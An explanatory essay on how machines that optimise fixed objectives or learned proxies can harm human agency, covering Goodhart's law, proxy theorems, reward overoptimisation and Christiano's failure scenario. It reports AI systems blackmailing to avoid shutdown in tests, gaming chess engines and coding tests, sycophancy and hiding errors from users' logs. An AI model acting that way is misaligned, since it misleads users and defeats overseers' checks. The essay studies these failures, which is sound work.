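# Human agency and meaning under machines that optimise fixed objectives

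## What does it mean for a machine to optimise a fixed objective?

Most artificial intelligence systems work by optimisation. Engineers choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, such as minutes watched, games won or errors made, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that maximises it, or minimises it in the case of errors. Route planners, chess programs, translation software and chat assistants were all developed this way. People disagree about how this method affects those exposed to it.

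Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is one of the method's chief critics. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives two reasons for concern. People can seldom write down everything they care about, so a capable machine may pursue what they wrote at the expense of what they left out. Even machines that served people well might leave them "progressively enfeebled", because the machines would be running everything. Whether he is right on either count depends on what it means for a machine to have an objective.

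### A video feed and its score

In the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an interview with Russell, the host describes YouTube's recommender as a system that typically maximises some measure of engagement, like viewing time. This is an interviewer's summary, not the company's account, and real feeds mix several signals, but the simple version shows the basic parts of a machine that optimises a fixed objective.

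Each time someone opens the app, the system picks a clip, and the number of minutes the person watches is the reward for that pick. The objective is the quantity the designers built the system to maximise, which here is total viewing time. The optimiser is the procedure that compares past picks with the minutes they brought in and adjusts the system to make the higher-scoring kinds of pick more frequent. Viewing time is also a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. The designers may hope that viewers find clips they are glad to have seen, but that is harder to measure than minutes watched.

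Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, writes the objective as a sum:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The aim is to make the expected value of the sum, its average over everything that might happen, as large as possible. Suppose one clip would hold a viewer for 10 minutes, after which he closes the app, while another would hold him for 6 minutes and leave him in the mood for 6 more. With γ at 0, the 10-minute clip wins. With γ at 0.9 the other clip wins, because 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4. The viewer is the same man in both cases. An engineer changed one constant, and the best-scoring feed is now one that takes account of what he will do next. (Russell goes further and claims that such feeds learn to change what their viewers want,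 which needs evidence of its own.)

An objective is fixed when people set it in advance and the system treats it as complete and certain, even if the site's engineers can rewrite the formula tomorrow. The feed may be very unsure which clip will hold a viewer, and it uses probabilities to represent that uncertainty, but it doesn't account for the possibility that minutes are the wrong thing to count.

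### The standard model

Russell uses the term "standard model" for the practice of building machines that optimise a fixed, known objective. He summarises it as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest".

He traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people act to get the best outcome on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. In the eighteenth, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, an internal measure of value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency acts as though maximising expected utility. One such condition is that someone who prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to milk, must also prefer tea to milk. When AI began in the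 1940s and 1950s, its founders needed a notion of intelligence, and this one prevailed. A machine counts as intelligent insofar as it acts in ways likely to achieve its objectives.

Neighbouring disciplines use the same scheme. Control theorists minimise cost functions. The designer of a heating controller, for instance, defines a cost that grows with the gap between the actual and the chosen temperature, and the controller works to keep that cost low. Statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. Within AI, a route planner receives a destination and a cost, such as driving time, and finds the path that minimises it. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and a discount factor and learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions.

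Russell thinks the mistake is to apply a definition of intelligence from people to machines. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the definition suits people because they are entitled to pursue their own objectives. It also suits them because their objectives are within them. A woman who sets out to earn more money can notice, halfway, that she is losing something she never thought to list as an objective, whereas a machine has only the objectives somebody put into it.

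Russell does not say that the standard model always fails. It works where people can state everything relevant within the machine's reach, as on a Go board. It fits medicine badly, since patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all have preferences about a treatment and nobody knows them in full at the start. He finds it odd that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines must be uncertain about the state of the world, and went on assuming perfect knowledge of the objective. (His remedy is a machine that is uncertain about that too.)

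He also says that the standard model makes a future of machines in control "almost inevitable", which is a much stronger claim than the argument so far supports. If the objective is incomplete, the result may differ from what people want. The amount of damage depends on how capable the machine is and whether anyone can stop it in time.

### Wiener's bottle factory and King Midas

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw that after 10 to 20 hours of practice, checkers programs could beat the people who had written them. He concluded that a machine can escape its maker's effective control without malfunctioning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that if people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interrupt, they had better be sure they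 have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the line off, but he lacked the information to know that he should. Wiener compares his position to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" provides a darker case, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death in the machinery at work.

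Russell's favourite example, which is not in Wiener's article, is King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches will turn to gold, including, as it turns out, his food and his daughter. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell treats the wish as a mis-specified objective. The gift works exactly as stated and nobody bears the king any malice, but he left things out of his wish. The myth illustrates well how a wish goes wrong, but it is a poor guide to how soon anyone would notice, because Midas learns of his error at the first meal while the bottle maker takes half a year.

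### How developers train a chat assistant

A simple feed optimises one number, but a chat assistant is trained in several stages, and the number it is trained to optimise changes from stage to stage. Training methods differ between companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a fair amount about its own.

Developers first pre-train a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast quantity of adjustable numbers, on enormous amounts of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The resulting network can continue almost any text, a medical leaflet as easily as a villain's speech. Developers then train it on sample conversations so that it answers like an assistant.

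Human ratings come next. A worker sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. This is still current practice. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to paid crowd workers, and its training-data summary for the model (Anthropic, 2026) mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning.

People cannot judge millions of answers, so developers use their choices to train a preference model, a further network that gives any answer a score. In the usual recipe, the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater would choose answer A over answer B:

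P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers' scores differ by one point, the preference model predicts about a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A three-point gap raises that to about 95%. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices. The score is therefore an estimate of a rater's judgement, which is itself a proxy for whether the answer was good.

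In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the assistant to make higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For some tasks, developers can skip the preference model and reward a result they can check, such as code that passes its tests.

The newest addition is a written statement of principles. Anthropic's earlier post, *Claude's Constitution*, explained that human feedback had previously determined a model's values implicitly, through thousands of separate choices, without anyone writing the values down. Anthropic now publishes a long document of principles and the reasons for them. According to its *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses this document to produce training material, including conversations, model answers and rankings of possible responses. A model guided by a written text therefore now does some of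 the ranking that people used to do.

### What designers want and what they get

What the designers want, what the training signal rewards and what the trained model pursues can all differ. The designers of a video feed may want satisfied viewers, while the training signal rewards minutes watched. The trained model may learn to serve cliffhangers, and keep serving them even to viewers who find them irritating and leave.

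Anthropic's own research shows gaps of this sort in assistants. Its models, like those of other companies, had sometimes behaved badly in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To train this behaviour away, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, made about 10,000 sample transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts by the preference model's score worked even worse. The researchers believe that the preference model of the time was poorly calibrated for judging good behaviour in such settings, so that it did not measure what the designers wanted.

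Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons worked far better, reducing the rate to about 3%. Narrower training did not generalise as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on invented temptations of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. These are a developer's tests of its own models in staged situations, and most of the experiments used training on examples rather than rewards. They are still good evidence that a model can learn something other than what its trainers intended.

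### Does a trained model seek its reward?

Russell himself supplies the main premise of a serious objection to calling any of these systems a maximiser of reward. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that two popular kinds of reinforcement learning agent contain no representation of the objective, and that the reward comes from the training set-up outside them. He infers that such an agent is "just an optimizer of that objective".

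If nothing inside an agent represents the objective, it is hard to see how the agent could be aiming at it. Some agents do come close to representing it. A Q-learning agent stores an estimate of the reward that each action will lead to and takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-search agent stores only tendencies to act, which reward strengthens or weakens during training. Developers generally train chat assistants with methods from the policy-search family. The tendencies remain after training, but an assistant that answers a tax question need not be earning any reward for it. Similarly, a pupil who got marks for neat handwriting may write neatly all her life without thinking about marks again.

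Some of the tendencies do not come from reward. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that a language model takes in norms from the human text it learns to predict, and that developers can influence which goals it pursues through later training and prompts. The blackmail research fits this rather well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and defaulted to what AIs in stories tend to do. When they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fiction about well-behaved AIs, with no reward involved, the blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%.

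I take the objection to be right as far as it goes — 

so a defender of Russell might reply — but the score still decides which tendencies survive. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training strengthens agreement, and the user gets flattery whether or not anything in the model aims at approval. That reply seems sound. The objection tells against the picture of a machine that schemes to keep its score high, which now needs showing case by case. It does little against the plainer worry that a bad signal breeds bad habits.

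Today's assistants have a fixed objective in a limited sense. During a stretch of training, the developer's scores are the objective, and the optimiser raises them without allowing for the possibility that they are wrong. In use, the assistant acts on learned tendencies and current instructions, and it can ask a user what she meant. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) likewise favour judgement over strict rules, disclaim any fixed set of "correct" values and expect to revise the text. But the text records what the designers want, and it reaches the model only through training methods they call "imperfect and imprecise". A feed that maximises viewing time is much closer to Russell's standard model, so findings about feeds do not apply to chat assistants without further argument.

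### Agency, autonomy, meaning and purpose

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, and Russell counts thermostats as agents. Human agency is a richer concept. It is a person's capacity to form goals, choose among real options and affect what happens. Autonomy is acting on one's own values and reasons, without manipulation. Meaning is what makes a life or an activity worthwhile to the person living it, beyond comfort or pleasure. Purpose is narrower. It is an aim that gives a person reason to make an effort, and one of several sources of meaning. Philosophers draw the lines between these four concepts in different places, but the four are distinct.

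A retired bridge engineer might have money, good health and an empty calendar. She can go where she likes and nobody manipulates her, so she has both agency and autonomy. She lacks purpose, since she has no bridge to work on. Her life still has meaning, some of it from listening to her granddaughter practise the cello, which takes no effort. A video feed might then draw her into a local campaign with clips that play on her fears and that she would disown if she saw how the system had picked them. If she gets up at six for the cause and the council changes its plans because of her, she has gained a purpose and kept a good deal of agency, but she has lost autonomy.

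Two claims about machines and people now need testing. The first is that a wrong objective harms agency, because a system that increases a number that leaves out something people care about reduces their ability to choose and act. The second is that machines which succeed at everything remove purpose, even when the objective contains no error. Russell reaches the second claim only after supposing, for the sake of argument, that researchers have overcome every technical obstacle. He points to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and nobody has useful work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he calls such a future a disaster, alongside nuclear war and the loss of a habitable climate.

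## Why can a machine succeed at its objective and still do harm?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes what goes wrong when a university department counts publications in order to improve its research. Counting helps at first. But people have limited time, and eventually they flood the journals with variations of the same paper, which keeps the count rising while the research gets worse.

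This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too general, because plenty of targets do some good.

We can treat any score as the thing people care about plus an error. If a machine picks the highest-scoring of a million options, the winner is probably excellent when the options differ a lot in real quality and large errors are very rare. But if a few options have enormous errors in their favour, the winner is probably one of those. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when raising the score further doesn't advance the goal,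 and strong when it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the score becomes less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong failure is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complicated and the error can grow in any direction the score leaves open. This is a judgement about the tails of the error distribution, which by their own account nobody can measure because nobody can write down the true goal. It is a reason for caution, but it isn't a basis for predicting whether or when a given system will fail.

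### A theorem about what the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an objective that leaves something out is bound to do harm. Neth points out that Russell had already expressed informally the intuition that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. True value rises with every attribute. The machine's proxy counts only J of them, where J is less than L, and rises with each one it counts. A cost function, which also rises with every attribute, determines which states are possible, so at some point having more of one attribute means having less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. All three functions are continuous, so small changes in the attributes never produce sudden jumps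 in their values. The machine moves through possible states and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

By their first theorem, if a machine settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the final state could not have been the best one available.

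A floor might be comfortable, so this does not yet show harm. The second theorem needs a further condition. For every level of true value, u, the set of states that the cost function allows and that are worth at least u must be compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. States far enough away in any direction must therefore be either unaffordable or worth less than u. The floors play no part in this condition. If it holds, then for any u, any proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute, there is some threshold such that, if the attribute's floor lies below it, complete optimisation brings true value down to u or lower. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails too.

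The proof uses the same trade. Compactness guarantees that one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score. From that state, if the floor is low enough, the machine can give up some of the omitted attribute to gain some of a counted one. The new state scores higher on the proxy than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A machine that keeps improving the proxy will eventually pass the highest score available to states worth at least u, and every state it visits after that is worth less than u. Since u can be any number, any level of harm is possible if the floor is low enough.

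### Three goods and twelve hours

Suppose three goods share 12 units, in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃. True value is ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The proxy is ln x₁ + ln x₂, which omits the third good and gives equal weight to the first two. The optimiser therefore divides any units it does not leave for the third good equally between the first two.

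| Left for x₃ | x₁ and x₂, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 5.995 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

When the optimiser starts with 10 units in the third good, it at first does what its designers hoped, raising both the proxy and true value until the split is equal. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true value falls. Cutting x₃ from 4 to 0.1 adds 0.79 to the proxy and lowers true value by 2.89, or about 3.6 points lost for each point gained. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.015 to the proxy and lowers true value by 2.29, or about 150 points lost for each point gained. The proxy can never exceed 3.584, so it can barely rise further, but true value has no lower limit and continues to fall as x₃ approaches zero.

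The example satisfies the theorem's conditions if each attribute is the logarithm of a good's amount. The theorem requires a low floor, and the logarithm of an amount close to zero is very low.

Now suppose the 12 units are a person's waking hours outside meals and chores, and a scheduling assistant scores her days on work and exercise. The third good is time for her own choices. She has four hours of it at the equal split, six minutes at 0.1, and 36 seconds at 0.01. That last cut adds less than three minutes each to work and exercise. Nobody told the assistant to control her, but it took her free time because it could use those minutes for work and exercise, and losing them never lowered the score.

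The logarithm implies that halving her free time does equal damage whether she has four hours left or four minutes, and that having none is infinitely bad. Few people would say that of a single busy day, but it is more plausible for a whole life.

### Do the assumptions hold?

In the model, the person can change the world only through the machine. A real user can ignore the schedule and go for a walk. The theorem therefore applies best where people have handed over control, or where an employer or public agency has done so for them, and less well to an app that someone can delete.

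Taking away an omitted attribute often frees no resources for the counted ones, although the cost function implies that it always does. A farmer who cares only about milk still feeds the cows. If our scheduled worker gets more done after an hour to herself, an assistant that scores her output has a reason to leave her that hour. This protects her free time only for as long as it helps the score, and only the amount that helps.

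Neth has two objections to the compactness condition. First, the condition shows harm only if the floors are low, and they may not be. In his example, the true value is the sum of two goods, x and y, but the proxy counts only x. Resources are limited so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither good can fall below zero. Maximising x leads to about 4.25 of x and none of y. The total therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each good, but rises slightly, from 4, for someone who started with 2 of each. Second, compactness excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, though proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

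He proposes a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state in which it sits at its floor is worse than today. By the first theorem, a machine that settles on the best proxy score must then leave people worse off than they were. Replace each ln x in the schedule with ln(1 + x), so that having no free time is bad but no longer infinitely bad. True value is 4.83 at the equal split and 3.89 when the machine has taken every minute. Compactness fails in this version, and the woman still loses. Actual Balance is the better foundation for the argument about agency, I would say, 

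because it asks only whether losing all of something would outweigh every gain elsewhere, and for time of one's own most people would agree that it would. It also makes the conclusion more modest. The machine does harm, but not without limit.

The theorems describe where a machine ends up if it optimises completely, but neither condition determines how long that takes.

An objective that includes everything people care about may still not prevent harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this for proxies that go up with every attribute people value but weigh the trade-offs differently than people do. Some possible states lie on a frontier, where no attribute can increase unless another falls. If people consider any point on that frontier terrible, some proxy of this kind leads a powerful optimiser to it. For example, a restaurant's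 AI system that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction might serve as many cheap meals as the budget allows and give up on satisfaction entirely.

Such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. Judging by the schedule, the harm depends heavily on the size of the error. If the assistant gives free time half its proper weight, she keeps 2.4 hours of it and true value drops from 4.16 to 4.01, a loss she might not mind. If it gives free time a hundredth of its proper weight, she keeps less than four minutes and true value drops to 0.76.

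### Optimising a learned reward

The preference models used to train chat assistants are learned proxies, and they can be wrong in ways that nobody would describe as an omission. In an example from Cross and colleagues, a railway junction has two switches and therefore four possible settings. A proxy could match human judgement on three of them and still give its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. A system that optimised this proxy would cause a collision every time, compared with a quarter of the time for one that picked settings at random.

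*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on this. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" preference model in place of human raters. They trained proxy preference models on its judgements, optimised language models against those proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

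One of their methods was to have the system write n answers and keep the one that the proxy liked best. For this method, they fitted the change in the gold score with the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the system's answers have moved from where they started, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, which made the curve predictable. Larger language models gave better answers overall, but they gained less from the optimisation, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance. Greater capability did not postpone the turn.

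The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation. Its gold standard was also a model, so the results show that one model's scores diverged from another's, but not how people would have judged the answers. Still, the pattern has held up reasonably well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar rise and fall in later work that trained models directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data, so developers cannot simply look up how many more ratings would delay the peak enough to be safe.

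### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task the score was meant to measure. The standard example is an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. By 2025 the same thing was happening in systems that followed instructions in ordinary language. Maier and colleagues cite tests in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a strong chess engine. Once the models had inferred that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

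Passing a set of tests is also a proxy, though it ought to be safer to reward than a rater's opinion. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models unseen problems in an environment built so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model looked for them anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix. Others went on to inspect the version-control system's stored data, or to search the file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the source code. The models searched mostly on the hardest problems, and some searched much more often and extensively than others.

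Gui believes that the models learned the habit during training, in environments where the answers did leak, and that it is no sign of intelligence. That fits the earlier point that reward selects tendencies whether or not anything in the model aims at reward. Gui's explanation is an inference from behaviour, because the experiment tested finished models and did not vary their training. There is also evidence that agents reason about the scoring itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, found that when OpenAI agents under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, they seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked rather than by stealing answers.

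This evidence makes it easier to believe one of the theorem's assumptions, that a capable system will find the states its designers forgot to rule out, but it doesn't measure a loss of human agency. A weak optimiser with a bad objective may never find those states.

### Stopping short of the maximum

If the last gains on a proxy do the most harm, one remedy is to forgo them. In the schedule, an assistant that stopped at a proxy score of 3.41, instead of continuing towards 3.58, would leave the woman a full hour of her own. The true value would also be 3.41, compared with −1.02 in the last row of the table.

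Cross and colleagues recommend designs of this sort, such as the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser ranks the available actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top few per cent. If it draws from the top 1% of some ordinary range of behaviour, it can make any given action at most 100 times as likely as it was in that range. The chance of a one-in-a-million accident would rise to at most one in 10,000. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow when ordinary behaviour is already very safe. A quantiliser doesn't help much if harmful actions are common, or if the system makes millions of choices and a single bad one is enough to cause the harm.

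Maier and colleagues want a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI as such, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Developers could stop training early to leave a margin, or restrict the model's capacity. But they cannot tell how large a margin to leave without knowing where the breaking point is. Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the gold model to check against.

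Neth discusses a less demanding version, in which we optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and build a better one. This requires a reliable sense of whether true value is rising or falling, but not a measurement of it. It also requires that the damage appear promptly and that the machine can be switched off.

### Correcting the objective as it goes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a more exact remedy, in which a person replaces the proxy at regular intervals. If the machine may destroy any amount of an attribute that the proxy omits for a tiny gain on the proxy, no interval is short enough, and the only safe move is to switch the machine off at once. They therefore assume an efficient machine, which sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy gain requires.

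The person then tells the machine to improve whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it takes. Within some neighbourhood of the present state, every gain on that proxy is a real gain. If the machine moves slowly enough to stay inside that neighbourhood until the next correction, the person can keep making real gains by repeating the process. In the schedule example, someone with one hour of work, one of exercise and ten of free time would be right to ask for more work and exercise. That proxy helps her at first, but she has to withdraw it by the time she reaches four hours of each, because pursuing it further would ruin her day.

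This blocks the conclusion if she can tell what matters most at each stage, and if the machine never moves faster than she can respond. Neth's reply is that the first requirement gives away the game. People use proxies because they cannot measure everything they care about, and this method requires them to know how much every attribute is worth at every step. I think that is too harsh as an objection to correction in general, 

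since a person may notice that she has no free time without being able to price it, though it is fair against the claim that correction guarantees improvement.

A machine could also leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Then any gain on a suitably built proxy is a gain in true value, because nothing else has changed. If free time were frozen at four hours, the assistant could only rearrange the other eight, and moving from six hours of work and two of exercise to four of each would raise true value from 3.87 to 4.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that freezing and correction together can reach the best possible state, if in each round the machine trades only between the attribute that matters most and the one that matters least. In practice, freezing every omitted attribute requires either knowing which attributes were omitted or forbidding the machine to change much at all.

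A simpler safeguard is a floor, such as a rule that she must have at least an hour to herself. In this example, that rule keeps true value at 3.41 or above, however hard the assistant optimises. It prevents disaster but still allows some loss, because the assistant will cut her free time to exactly one hour. Somebody also has to think of free time before they can write the rule.

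## Why can such failures be hard to observe?

Every remedy for a bad proxy depends on somebody noticing that things are getting worse. The woman with the scheduling assistant can count her free hours, but Wiener's bottle maker had no such warning. Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turns raters' choices into an assistant's training score. He has described how a whole society could end up in the bottle maker's position.

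*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) supposes that developers fail to achieve intent alignment, so that AI systems do not reliably try to do what their users want, and that people deploy those systems widely anyway. This differs from the stock picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious machine takes its makers by surprise. Part I describes what happens when such systems become very good at raising whatever people can measure. It gives reasons for its story but no data, so each step needs checking separately.

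### Why trial and error favours what people can measure

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever would persuade him. Either way, she soon learns whether she has succeeded. If she instead wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, which depends on whether Alice would help bring about the kind of society he wants, she has no quick way to check whether her help was good. She has to understand the question and know why a piece of advice is likely to have good results.

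Christiano lists other pairs in which the first goal is easier to measure than the second: reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, raising someone's reported satisfaction versus helping them live well, and increasing their wealth on paper versus increasing their control over resources. People already find the measurable goal easier to pursue. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can test a huge number of strategies against a score.

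Tobias Baumann, commenting on the post, asked why AI should make this worse, since organisations already chase what they can measure and a generally intelligent machine ought to be able to pursue a goal that is hard to measure. Christiano replied that "machine learning" mostly refers to a few techniques for trying many things and doing more of what works, or for choosing whatever a model predicts will work. Both approaches need a signal of what works. He agreed that AI does not have to work this way. His argument therefore applies to present methods and their descendants, and its main premise would no longer hold if a method could learn hard-to-measure goals.

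### How proxies come apart in business, policing and law

A police force that wants less crime can count complaints and survey people about how safe they feel. At first, better policing improves both numbers. When the easy gains run out, a system that optimises the numbers can still improve them by suppressing complaints and hiding information about the force's failures. Christiano expects companies that maximise profit to shift similarly from serving customers to manipulating them and capturing regulators. Their investors would own ever more valuable shares and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. Legislation that only has to look effective would eventually make it harder for voters to see the problems it was supposed to solve.

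In the policing, investment and law examples, but not the scheduling assistant one, the optimiser ends up damaging the evidence people would use to judge it.

People will fix such problems for a while by improving the proxies and banning particular abuses. A regulator who discovers that the police are suppressing complaints might commission an independent survey of residents. But Christiano argues that as the system grows more complicated, the right repair becomes too hard to find by unaided human reasoning, so people use trial and error for that too. If the regulator uses a machine learning system to choose reforms, that system must be given a score to optimise, perhaps the result of the new survey, and this score is another proxy. Eventually, millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals together obstruct attempts at large repairs.

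There may be no agreed moment of failure. Many people would sense that something had gone wrong, but their demands for reform would be badly aimed. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. People really would get richer for a time, and looking prosperous is one of the things the system optimises, so informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether things were going well. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, treats this ambiguity as one of five mechanisms that could make the situation permanent. The others are competition, lobbying by those who profit, dependence on the systems, and resistance from the systems themselves. (Work on gradual disempowerment has since developed the social side of this argument.)

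Part II of the post concerns systems that seek influence for themselves. Doing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so a policy that seeks influence could score as highly as one that does what its designers intended. Christiano does not know how often training would find such policies. Giving more power to systems that seem well behaved would reward the appearance of good behaviour. Influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack set off more automation failures than people could recover from. Human control would then end abruptly. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from such a catastrophe and so would have reason to police one another.

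Part I does not distinguish between several reasons why nobody might raise the alarm. The measure that a system optimises may also be the one people watch for signs of trouble. Evaluators may see only part of what happened. The harm may build up slowly, or reach many people in small amounts. The people affected may change their standards. These reasons need to be separated because a remedy for one may not address another. For example, following users for ten years does not help an evaluator who cannot see the error log.

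### When the measure is also the alarm

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the assistant sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), a few days later.

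The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were concerned more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test that measured sycophancy, so it could not quantify their unease. It released the model on the basis of the favourable results, and later said that this decision was wrong.

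The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault because it measured something very close to what the new reward had increased. If training teaches a model to please people, the people who try it will like it. The testers' unease was useful evidence because it came from outside that measure, but it was easy to discount for the same reason.

The episode is also evidence against the more pessimistic parts of Christiano's story, because users complained publicly within days and OpenAI reversed the change. But those users could compare the new model with the previous week's. If the same shift had come in small steps over a year of updates, they would have had no clear before and after to compare.

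Outside evaluators face a related problem when a model pursues a high score rather than the intended task. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated, and METR does not regard the figures as robust.

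The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as success, the model passes 70% and its horizon is longer than eight hours. If cheating counts as failure, it passes 40% and its horizon is shorter. If the three cheated tasks are left out, it passes 57%. Each rule is defensible, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the work, but nobody saw it do so. All three rules count any cheating the evaluator missed as success.

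### When evaluators see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Russell, examines what an assistant learns from people who see only part of its work. It uses the example of a user who asks an assistant to install two pieces of software and later reads a log of the results. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

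Let G be the true value of everything the assistant did. The user cannot see everything, so she judges from the log, averaging G over what might have happened and weighting each possibility by how likely she thinks it is. Call this average G_obs. Her choices between two logs follow the preference model in the first section, with G_obs in place of the true value. If every course of events produces one definite log, the system can learn only G_obs, even from unlimited comparisons, and the assistant learns to maximise how good its work looks to her.

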